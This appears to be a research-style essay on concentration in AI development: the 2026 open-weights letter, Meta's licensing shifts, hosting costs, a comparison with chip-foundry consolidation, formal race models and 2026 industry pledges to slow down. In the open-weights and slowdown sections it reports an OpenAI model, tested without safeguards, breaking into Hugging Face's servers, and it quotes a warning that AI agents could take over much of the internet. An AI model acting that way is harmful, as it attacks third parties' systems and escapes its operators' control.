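On 24 July 2026, Jensen Huang shared an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), in his first post on X. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising the letter, though it is often linked with Nvidia because of Huang's post. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, reports that Kimi K3 had come out eight days before the post and that Washington was debating whether to restrict Chinese open models.

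The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They argued that open weights let small organisations use advanced AI without training it themselves, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also defended distillation as a legitimate technique.

Most of the 25 original signatories stood to gain from cheap, widely available models. Nvidia and Dell sell hardware, Microsoft sells cloud computing, and Box, Perplexity and Replit build products on top of models. The letter also called for more access to compute for start-ups and researchers, which would bring business to several signatories. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had joined, including the chip makers AMD and Intel and the cloud companies Amazon and CoreWeave, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

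Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. That slightly overstates the divide, because Microsoft resold OpenAI's models and Meta's Muse Spark was closed at the time. Developers of closed models signed too, OpenAI within a day and Google the day after, though 心怡 cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic had been warning Washington about Chinese open models only days earlier. Signing was easy because the letter commits nobody to releasing anything.

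Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days later it published a reply by Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, but called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation and warned of cyber and biological attacks. Anthropic also has a financial interest, because it makes its money from closed models. Since companies on both sides have money at stake, their positions on the letter are poor evidence of whether open weights reduce concentration. According to Mozilla, the US government considered a ban and decided against it.

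### Meta's changes of policy

Anyone who builds on free models depends on the sponsor to keep paying for new ones. Meta has changed its policy twice in recent years, so its record is a useful test of that dependence.

| Date | Meta's model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to April 2025 | Llama 2 to Llama 4 | Open, with some conditions |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at launch |
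| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters | Open |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open, with more conditions |

Meta published no open successor to its Llama models in the sixteen months between Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer. *Life After Llama* describes the closed Muse Spark as a pivot away from Meta's open-weights strategy. Developers who had built on Llama could keep the weights they had but could not count on better ones. When Muse Spark launched, Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported Zuckerberg's promise that the Muse family would include open models. Meta kept that promise four months later with Muse Glimmer.

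Muse Spark Open is Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. Meta released it 71 days after the closed version, when it already had two stronger models. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta would not say in September whether it would open Muse Spark 1.3. Meta has therefore resumed releasing open weights, but it no longer opens its best model as it did under its Llama policy.

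Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion for each token, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Lambert places it ahead of GLM-5.2 but behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models that had been out for two to three months. It was still the best American open model by a wide margin, and Lambert thinks it and Reflection's first model roughly halved the gap between American and Chinese open models.

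Muse Spark Open's licence is stricter than Llama's, which required a separate agreement only from companies with more than 700 million monthly users. According to Lambert, a company that deploys the model needs a separate licence if its whole business has revenue of more than $20 million a month, though accounts of this limit differ. Lambert's figure would cover companies with annual revenue just over $240 million, far less than a technology giant's. Products must also display the words "Built with Muse", and users must accept Meta's acceptable-use rules. Internal research and applications are free.

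These conditions extend to the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether another developer may train its own model on them. Such training, known as distillation, is one of the main ways an open model could help a competitor. Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations, but a large company with cautious lawyers may not want to rely on that.

### gpt-oss, Nemotron and Beam

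OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger of the two has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Its licence allows companies to use it regardless of their revenue. OpenAI kept its stronger models closed, so it could attract developers without giving away much of what it was selling. Nvidia has a motive to release its Nemotron models because it sells chips, and anyone who runs a model needs hardware.

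By October 2026, neither family was close to the leading models. Lambert writes that without Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western open model. Beam was the weaker of the two.

Reflection is unusual among companies that fund open-weight models because it has no advertising or chip business to pay for them. It will have to earn back its chip rental costs from customers who could download its main product, or keep finding investors. Nvidia can afford to fund open-weight models for much longer.

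American sponsors of open models may matter more than their models' scores suggest. Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, even when the Chinese models are released first.

### The cost of running a very large model

Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 816 gigabytes, so it fits. To produce each token, the computers must read the 42 billion active parameters, or 42 gigabytes, from memory at 1.2 terabytes a second. If the two machines take turns, the limit is

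1,200 ÷ 42 ≈ 29 tokens a second

That is fast enough for one person but not for a company with thousands of customers.

A company could instead rent a server with eight H100 chips, whose combined 640 gigabytes of memory would hold the model if it were compressed to half a byte per parameter, or 408 gigabytes. At $2 per chip-hour, the server costs about $140,000 a year. The day after the release, five hosting companies were selling access to the model for $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, according to *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026). A customer that sends three input tokens for each output token would pay an average of $2 per million, so $140,000 would buy 70 billion tokens. A host is therefore cheaper unless the company uses around 190 million tokens a day, even before counting the cost of engineers to maintain the server.

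Larger models need more memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and even at half a byte each, storing them in GPU memory would take 18 H100s.

In Mozilla's survey, 27% of developers named infrastructure and computing costs as an obstacle, more than named any other. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla blames poor tools more than weak models, which is plausible, since only 17% of developers complained about performance.

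Most organisations will therefore use a host. They still gain some independence because they can switch hosts and keep the same model, whereas a customer who leaves a closed developer usually loses the model too. But hosts need chips and data centres, so open weights move some of the revenue from model developers to the suppliers of computing, where the OECD sees the greater risks to competition.

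### How far open weights offset concentration

Open models are now widely used. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. In August 2026, eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter had open weights. Open models accounted for only a quarter of OpenRouter traffic in December 2025, so their position there has probably improved a good deal, though OpenRouter handles a small and unusual part of the market.

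Open-weight releases have spread control over models behind the frontier more than they have spread sales, and they have not spread compute at all. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while free alternatives were only months behind their best models. Customers evidently pay for the newest capability, or for reliability and support.

Open models kept improving during Meta's sixteen-month absence because Chinese developers took over. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all released stronger models than Llama 4 in that time. This is good evidence that open-weight development can continue after losing a major sponsor. The shift also left users dependent on Chinese companies, which made seven of the eight open models in OpenRouter's top ten. The American government then considered banning these companies' models.

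Supporters of open weights reply that a sponsor can only stop future releases. Nobody can recall the copies already on other people's computers, so a hospital that built a system on Llama can keep running it indefinitely. However, the model falls further behind the frontier every month. At the rate Ho and colleagues measured, the frontier advances by 0.73 units in sixteen months, more than the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

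Recipients can slow this decline by training the old weights further, as Z.ai says it did with its own base model to make GLM-5.3, but few of them could match Z.ai's spending on research compute. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski therefore calls for a research commons with public and philanthropic funding, frontier-scale compute and leading scientists. Konwinski admits that even this would not match the largest developers' budgets. The commons would therefore widen access to research without necessarily adding another frontier developer.

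Nobody can recall released weights, which is also the main safety objection to releasing them. The letter's signatories accept that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and recommends adding outside safeguards, but an attacker with a private copy can leave out the safeguards and try to undo the training. The signatories' comparison with open-source software is weak here, because most users of a flawed program will want the fix, while someone who downloaded a model for its hacking ability has no reason to install a safer version.

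The signatories' better argument is that defenders need capable models too. 心怡 describes how, in July 2026, an OpenAI model running without its safeguards in an internal test broke into Hugging Face's servers. Safety restrictions prevented American commercial models from helping to analyse the attack, so the investigators used a local copy of GLM-5.2. Releasing a model some months after its closed version, as Meta did, gives defenders time to find weaknesses before attackers have the weights, but it also prolongs the developer's sole control of the model.

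## A historical comparison: consolidation in leading-edge chip manufacturing

The industry that makes AI chips has already gone through the kind of consolidation that people predict for frontier AI. In 2003 about 25 companies could manufacture the most advanced logic chips, which perform calculations rather than store data. Today three can: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. Factories became more expensive throughout that period. Some of this history applies to AI developers, but several of the forces that drove companies out of chip manufacturing are weak or missing in AI.

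### From 25 manufacturers to three

Each new generation of chips packs more transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, into the same area. Chip makers name generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones, but the names are largely marketing. Wong and Plummer (2023) note that Intel's 10-nanometre chips are roughly equivalent to 7-nanometre chips from TSMC or Samsung. Deciding which companies are at the leading edge therefore takes some judgement, as it does in AI.

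| Year | Leading generation, roughly | Manufacturers | Cost of one factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 130 nm | 25 | $1.6 billion |
| 2012 | 22 nm | About 12 | $4.2 billion |
| 2017 | 14 nm | 4 | $7 billion |
| 2020 | 7 nm | 3 | $9.6 billion |
| 2025 | 2–3 nm | 3 | $16 billion |

The first three counts come from The Next Platform's report on a 2017 talk by Stacy Smith, then Intel's head of manufacturing. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) gives nearly the same figures, but it cites a 2017 source named Smith, so this is probably the same count. WikiChip, a reference site, also found only three manufacturers left in 2020.

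Thompson and Spanuth put the cost of a new factory at $7 billion and found that it had risen 11% a year for 25 years. The other costs in the table come from applying that rate to earlier and later years. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025) gives a range of $15 billion to $20 billion. The table's figure for 2025 falls within that range, so costs seem to have kept rising at about the same rate. Each generation of chips also needs a new manufacturing process, and in 2017 developing one cost roughly as much as the factory.

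### How each exit helped the survivors

A chip factory processes wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many chips. Suppose a manufacturer spends $7 billion developing a process and uses it for four years in one factory that handles 60,000 wafers a month. The factory will make 2.9 million wafers, so development costs about $2,400 per wafer. For a rival that spends the same amount but has three such factories, the figure is about $800. If both charge the same price, the rival has about $1,600 more per wafer to spend on price cuts or on developing the next process.

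Sooner or later the smaller manufacturer skips a generation. Customers who need the newest chips take their orders to a remaining manufacturer, which can spread its development costs over more wafers. Its engineers also get more practice at finding defects, so more chips on each wafer work. The next generation costs more, and the smallest remaining company has to decide whether to invest in it or skip it while facing stronger rivals.

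In 2019 TSMC was the only company making 7-nanometre chips purely for other firms, according to EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes*. Between 2014 and 2019, its revenue per wafer rose by 13%, while revenue per wafer fell by 2% at GlobalFoundries, 14% at Taiwan's UMC and 19% at China's SMIC.

Rising costs probably explain only about half of the decline in the number of manufacturers, though. Thompson and Spanuth find that factory and process costs together grew 13% a year while the chip market grew 5%. Over thirteen years, that would reduce the ratio of market size (*S*) to fixed cost (*F*) 2.6-fold. Under the free-entry formula, *n* = √(*S*/*F*) − 1, the number of manufacturers should have fallen from 25 to about 15, but it fell to four.

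The newest chips made up perhaps 30% of the chip market, and that segment may have grown more slowly than the market as a whole. Leaving manufacturing also became easier, because a company could still sell advanced chips by designing them and having a contract manufacturer, known as a foundry, make them. Foundries keep their factories busy by serving customers whose demand peaks at different times, and they spread research costs across those customers, according to ICLE, an American research centre on law and economics. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reports that IBM lost $700 million on its two main chip factories in 2013 and 2014, then paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its chip manufacturing. IBM continued to design its own processors.

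Thompson and Spanuth projected that the market would support only one leading-edge manufacturer by some point between 2026 and 2032. They meant this as a sign that the trends could not continue, and the trends did change. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* argues that demand for AI chips gave manufacturers a new reason to pay for further generations as the old reason was running out. Three companies can still make leading-edge chips, but the market is close to a monopoly by sales. TSMC has about 90% of contracts for the most advanced chips, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025). Its management said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators used TSMC technology.

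### GlobalFoundries' exit in 2018

GlobalFoundries was the last company to leave, and its reasons are unusually well documented. It had grown out of factories that AMD, Singapore's Chartered and IBM gave up. *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development* (Shilov and Cutress, 2018) reports that its owner, the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, had spent well over $20 billion on it in ten years. Its sales had risen from $4.1 billion in 2013 to $6.2 billion in 2017, and its one leading-edge factory was full, but it had not made a profit under its previous chief executive.

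On 27 August 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped work on its 7-nanometre process, a few months before customers were due to submit their first designs. Gary Patton, its chief technology officer, said technical problems had played no part in the decision. But the schedule had slipped, and AMD, the company's main customer, had already designed its first 7-nanometre product for TSMC's process.

Shilov and Cutress explain that GlobalFoundries' one factory could process 60,000 wafers a month, too few to cover development costs at a competitive price. Building a second factory or an extension, and developing another generation or two, would have cost a further $10 billion to $15 billion, or about two years' sales. The company also could not stop at 7 nanometres, because customers spend heavily on designing chips for a particular process and would have wanted to know that 5 and 3 nanometres would follow.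 It would therefore have had to commit to a series of investments, each larger than the last, and Inflection faced much the same problem in AI.

In Moore's *GlobalFoundries CTO on Why the Company Abandoned the “Bleeding Edge”*, Patton said that there were fewer leading-edge customers and that they needed less capacity with each generation, while research costs kept rising. In its own announcement, the company similarly argued that customers were staying longer with each generation to get more out of their spending on designs (GlobalFoundries 2018). Because GlobalFoundries was leaving the leading edge, it had an interest in describing that market as small. TSMC's later growth suggests that the leading edge was worth a great deal to a company with enough volume.

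The same day, AMD announced that it would move all its 7-nanometre production to TSMC (Slashdot, *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development*). GlobalFoundries survived by specialising in older generations, and its 2025 revenue of about $6.8 billion was slightly higher than in 2017.

Experts disagreed about how much the exit mattered. In Communications of the ACM, Gargini argued that two manufacturers were enough and three were great, since Samsung could do much of what TSMC did. Shih asked whether less competition would slow progress and called the consolidation troubling for American manufacturing. Progress has continued, but customers now have few alternatives to TSMC.

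### Whether governments can buy a place

Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's state investment fund, spent more than $20 billion trying to make GlobalFoundries a leading-edge chip manufacturer before it gave up. Other governments have kept funding similar attempts.

| Recipient | State support | Position |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC | Part of tens of billions of dollars in Chinese subsidies for the chip industry | Makes advanced chips, but some generations behind TSMC |
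| Intel | American subsidies and, since August 2025, a government shareholding | Still at the leading edge, with few outside customers |
| Rapidus | Funding from the Japanese government | A new company that planned to start mass production at 2 nanometres in 2027 |
| Several companies in the EU | Part of more than €52 billion in public and private commitments | Almost no production below 5 nanometres |

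SMIC has had problems besides money. The newest generations of chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints circuit patterns with very short-wavelength light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines, and export controls keep them out of China. IAPS's *Introduction to AI Chip Making in China* adds that corruption and waste have affected China's main chip fund, and that it is unclear how well the leading firms can absorb more money. Even so, SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips with older machines, which is further than GlobalFoundries got. The subsidies have given China a domestic supplier, but they have been expensive and the supplier is still some distance behind the frontier.

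Intel began with decades of experience and the profits from its own processors. In January 2026, the Stanford Emerging Technology Review described it as "in trouble" and reported that some former directors wanted it to separate design from manufacturing. The OECD cites a report that Intel has started large-scale production of its most advanced chips in the United States after investing $32 billion. State support may have helped keep a third manufacturer in leading-edge production, but Intel still has to win customers from TSMC.

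Rapidus would be the best test, because it is trying to enter at the leading edge without having produced earlier generations of chips. It has to show that it can make chips in volume and find enough buyers. A successful prototype would not be enough, since GlobalFoundries also had a process that reportedly worked.

Europe has mostly spent its money on areas other than leading-edge chipmaking. A Council of the EU document lists European strengths in power electronics, sensors and manufacturing equipment, but says the EU still depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips. ASML, the only supplier of a vital machine, is European, so having the supplier evidently doesn't give a region the ability to use the machine.

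Government funding can bring a chipmaker to the leading edge under some conditions. Taiwan's government put up about half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987, when the industry had many manufacturers and a newcomer could build its skills over several generations of chips. No government has yet funded a new company's way to today's leading edge. A state that can afford an AI training programme but cannot get export licences for the chips is in a position similar to SMIC's.

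### Testing the comparison with AI

People learn to run a chip factory largely on the job. *Nanomodular Electronics* (2023) observes that fewer people now know how, because the industry has consolidated and its workforce is ageing. Each company's exit therefore made entry harder for later companies. AI developers have unwritten knowledge too, and SpaceX's trouble in using its own chips shows how much it matters. But DeepSeek and Moonshot got within months of the frontier partly by reading published methods, while SMIC has spent years trying to catch up. Meta rebuilt its research group by hiring a few people from rivals. That would be much harder in a factory, where the skill is spread across thousands of employees and depends on particular machines.

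Model weights are much easier to copy than chips, which makes it easier for competitors to follow the AI leaders but also easier for one leader to serve nearly everyone. A company that takes apart a TSMC chip can study it but still cannot make one, whereas anyone who downloads a model's weights has a working product. Open weights and distillation therefore limit what AI leaders can charge for last year's capability, while TSMC faces no equally direct limit on its prices. But when TSMC's factories are full, it must build another, which leaves room for rivals in the meantime. An AI leader can meet new demand by copying its model onto as many chips as it can rent.

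Chip factories last far longer than AI models. Intel used to write off its equipment over four years, but it lengthened the period to five around 2016 and, for some production machinery, to eight in 2023. Old factories can keep earning money after that. A model may lose its customers within months, so its developer has much less time to recover the cost. This short life is hard on small developers, but it also gives all developers frequent chances to try again. Meta failed with Llama 4 and was back near the frontier about eighteen months later. GlobalFoundries has not returned to the leading edge in eight years, and a company that tried would need years just to build the factory.

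In both industries, many customers do not need the newest generation. GlobalFoundries expected chips of 12 nanometres and above to make up about 75% of the chip market in 2022, and last year's AI models are good enough for many office tasks. Customers who do need the newest generation pay far more for it, and AI developers are among them when they buy chips. CSET's *AI Chips* estimated in 2020 that running the same AI application on older or general-purpose chips could cost tens to thousands of times more. Developers cannot easily turn to GlobalFoundries or SMIC, so the demand that once kept older chip factories in business does little to reduce the AI industry's dependence on TSMC.

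The biggest difference from chip manufacturing is that AI developers can rent their main input. A chip manufacturer has to build its own factory and fill it, while OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier mostly on rented computers. They are more like Nvidia, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which design chips and pay a foundry to make them. According to Epoch AI, hardware and computing time account for 54% to 62% of spending at leading AI companies, so developers can rent more than half of what they need.

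Renting doesn't guarantee a competitive market. Any chip designer can approach TSMC, yet the OECD cites estimates that Nvidia has more than 80% of the market for AI graphics processors. Nvidia's software and early start helped keep rivals out, much as owning a factory would have. Renters also depend on capacity being available. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, described in May how developers were restricting customers' use, cutting research or training smaller models because they could not get enough compute.

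### What carries over to AI developers

The need for volume is the part of the precedent that applies most directly to AI developers. Like GlobalFoundries, a developer with few customers must keep paying for new generations of its technology to keep those customers. When it stops, its customers and some of its researchers move to the remaining developers. The exits of Inflection and Adept fit this pattern.

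The pressure to consolidate has so far been different in AI. Chipmaking costs grew faster than the chip market year after year. In AI, the combined quarterly revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI grew about fivefold in the year to September 2026, while OpenAI's spending on compute was on course to triple. If sales keep growing faster than costs, the market can support more developers. But one year is a short record, and developers may raise their spending to match their sales, as Sutton's theory of sunk costs predicts.

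A reversal would also affect AI developers much faster. If development costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year while sales only doubled each year, the ratio of sales to costs would worsen as much in one year as it did for chip makers in nearly eight. A shake-out like the one that took fifteen years in chip manufacturing could then happen in two or three years in AI.

Chip manufacturing depends on unwritten factory skills and a single supplier of essential machines, and returning after an exit is nearly impossible. These conditions apply mainly to chip suppliers and affect AI developers indirectly, through the price of compute and decisions about who gets scarce chips. TSMC's position alone doesn't reduce the number of developers, because a supplier usually gains from having many customers bidding against each other. Some suppliers pay to keep more buyers in business. The OECD notes that ASML has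 bought a stake in Mistral, and that Nvidia has agreed to buy any capacity that the cloud company CoreWeave cannot sell before 2032. The greater danger for a small developer is a shortage in which the largest customers have already reserved most of the chips.

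## Race dynamics: formal models and how developers have behaved

The number of AI developers matters for safety as well as prices, because a developer that cuts corners on safety to avoid falling behind may endanger everyone, whereas a chip maker that fell behind mostly hurt itself. A common argument is that fewer developers would race less dangerously, because each would have fewer rivals to fear. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal version of this argument. Its model supports the argument under most conditions but not all, and in it the size of the leader's advantage matters at least as much as the number of teams.

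### How the model works

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a skill level *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

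A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the teams' enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. At μ = 1, a team with no skill can match the most skilled team taking every precaution if it drops all its own precautions. At μ = 5, dropping them makes up for only a fifth of the difference in skill.

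Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's skill, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the gain is *es* × ε/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and its AI would then be slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. The two amounts are equal when

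*s* = μ/(*en*)

or *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than that. With more teams in the race, each is less likely to win and has less to lose from its own carelessness, while the gain from cutting a corner stays the same.

If all teams know each other's skill, only the gap Δ between the best two matters. To draw level, the second team must set its safety Δ below the leader's level, *s*, which gives it an expected payoff of *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal at *s* = Δ/*e*, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to undercut it. With *e* = 0.5, a leader 0.1 ahead chooses *s* = 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster, while a leader 0.5 ahead can be completely safe.

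In the remaining case, each team knows only its own skill and chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Less skilled teams therefore take greater risks.

### Two teams and five

The paper compares two teams with five at an enmity of 0.5. Its formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
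|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams raise the risk when skill matters little, whatever the teams know about skill levels, but lower it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own level. In the second case only unskilled teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely unskilled. At this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two once μ, the importance of skill, passes about 3.8. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own.

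Frontier developers probably come closest to the bottom row, because anyone can test their released models. In that case, adding teams raises the risk by shrinking the average gap between the top two, which is μ/3 with two teams and μ/6 with five. For a given gap, the number of teams doesn't affect the risk. A close contest between two developers can therefore be much riskier than a larger field with a clear leader. Two teams that are 0.1 apart run an 80% risk, while five teams with a leader 0.4 ahead run a 20% risk.

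Less enmity also reduces the risk. With five teams, μ = 1 and every team's skill known, halving *e* to 0.25 cuts the risk from 67% to 45%, almost as much as removing three teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to firms that promise in advance to share extreme profits. Such a promise should work much like lower enmity, since a firm would be less badly off if it lost the race.

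Nobody has measured μ or *e* for AI developers, so none of these percentages is a forecast. The model also has a single race with a single winner, whereas real developers release new systems every few months, and any of these might cause harm. If each developer ran an independent 5% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 10% with two developers and 23% with five, even without pressure to race.

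### Repeated races and private losses

Later models replace the single race with many rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams share a market in proportion to their speed, and those that skip precautions work faster but earn nothing if they are caught. If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, one careless team out of two gets 60% of the market instead of 50%, a gain of a fifth. One out of five gets 27% instead of 20%, a gain of more than a third. Leaving aside the final prize and the cost of precautions, a 17% chance of being caught would cancel the gain with two teams, but with five the chance would have to be 27%. So this model also suggests that it is better to have few developers, and that weaker supervision would be enough to restrain them.

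A developer's incentive to be careful also depends on who suffers from a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team receives a payoff of zero after a disaster. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), the teams that took risks lose their own benefits, and the danger grows each time the winner skips precautions. Even without an agreement, a developer has a reason to be careful if it expects to bear most of the damage itself, but not if it expects the public to bear it.

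Experiments raise some doubt about how safe a large lead is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of risk, and found that falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. In the 2013 model, a team that is far enough behind stops taking risks to compete. If real laggards take more risks instead, a leader's caution protects people only until a laggard catches up. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that language models playing a similar game used more extreme strategies than people did, so they are a poor substitute for human players.

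Racing may also make an agreement less likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would leave less time for safety research and make it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on it. It predicts that officials who fear falling behind will tolerate even a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

### The call to slow down

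In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI developers described the problem in much the same terms in *Pacing the Frontier*, writing that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in AI development (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the July incident in which an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face's servers. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over much of the internet.

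In the essay, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's; common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries; and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He did not propose halting training. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research.

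*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. OpenAI also accepted the embedded evaluators, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026).

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, refused to join calls for coordination and said that each company should ensure the safety of its own technology, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026) reported his argument that competition and market forces would push companies to make their models safe. Meta had delayed its own Muse assistant for months, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026), so he was rejecting coordination rather than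 all delays.

This disagreement is partly about who pays for an accident. Zuckerberg's argument works for harms that drive away customers or lead to lawsuits against the developer. It works less well for the kind of attack Amodei described, which could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage to people who have never dealt with the developer.

### How much time the pledges buy

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had since begun working with embedded evaluators and had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026).

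The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who published the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, including much of the work that leads to the next model.

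The second essay also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence, so the estimates below are not independent of each other.

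| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |

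All of these fall well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. Even the 60-day wait has a limited effect, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Lifland's estimate for the six-week delay also affects how much credit Anthropic deserves for it. If the delay sets progress back by only a few days, Anthropic gave up little of its position in the race. But the estimate covers only the delay, and RogerDearnaley points out in a reply to StanislavKrym's post that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

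### Whether having few developers made agreement easier

Four companies were able to endorse a slower pace within an afternoon and evening partly because there were only four of them. It is hard to imagine the 47 developers in the OECD's count doing the same. But the four had also just seen the same alarming incident, and an endorsement required little of them. By early December, they had not agreed on a common limit on the pace of development.

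Competition was still an obstacle to cooperation on safety. Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public and that the White House did not want to lose ground to China. However, OpenAI postponed its share sale beyond 2026 while it continued its safety work, which is a more expensive signal than a statement.

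When a few large companies sell most frontier models, they can more easily agree to slow the release of better ones, but outsiders have more reason to distrust the agreement. It may also look like a cartel, a legal problem that many small companies would not have. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law a ruse.

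Meta did sign a weaker agreement, a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Six AI firms joined it on 29 September, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Meta among them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." All six could accept common procedures, presumably because none of them had to slow down.

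### One refusal and a follower a few months behind

Meta released Muse Wonder a month after the call to slow down, and its models came close to the frontier. Forlini compares the situation to a game in which the weakest link decides the result, so a slowdown without Meta could amount to no slowdown.

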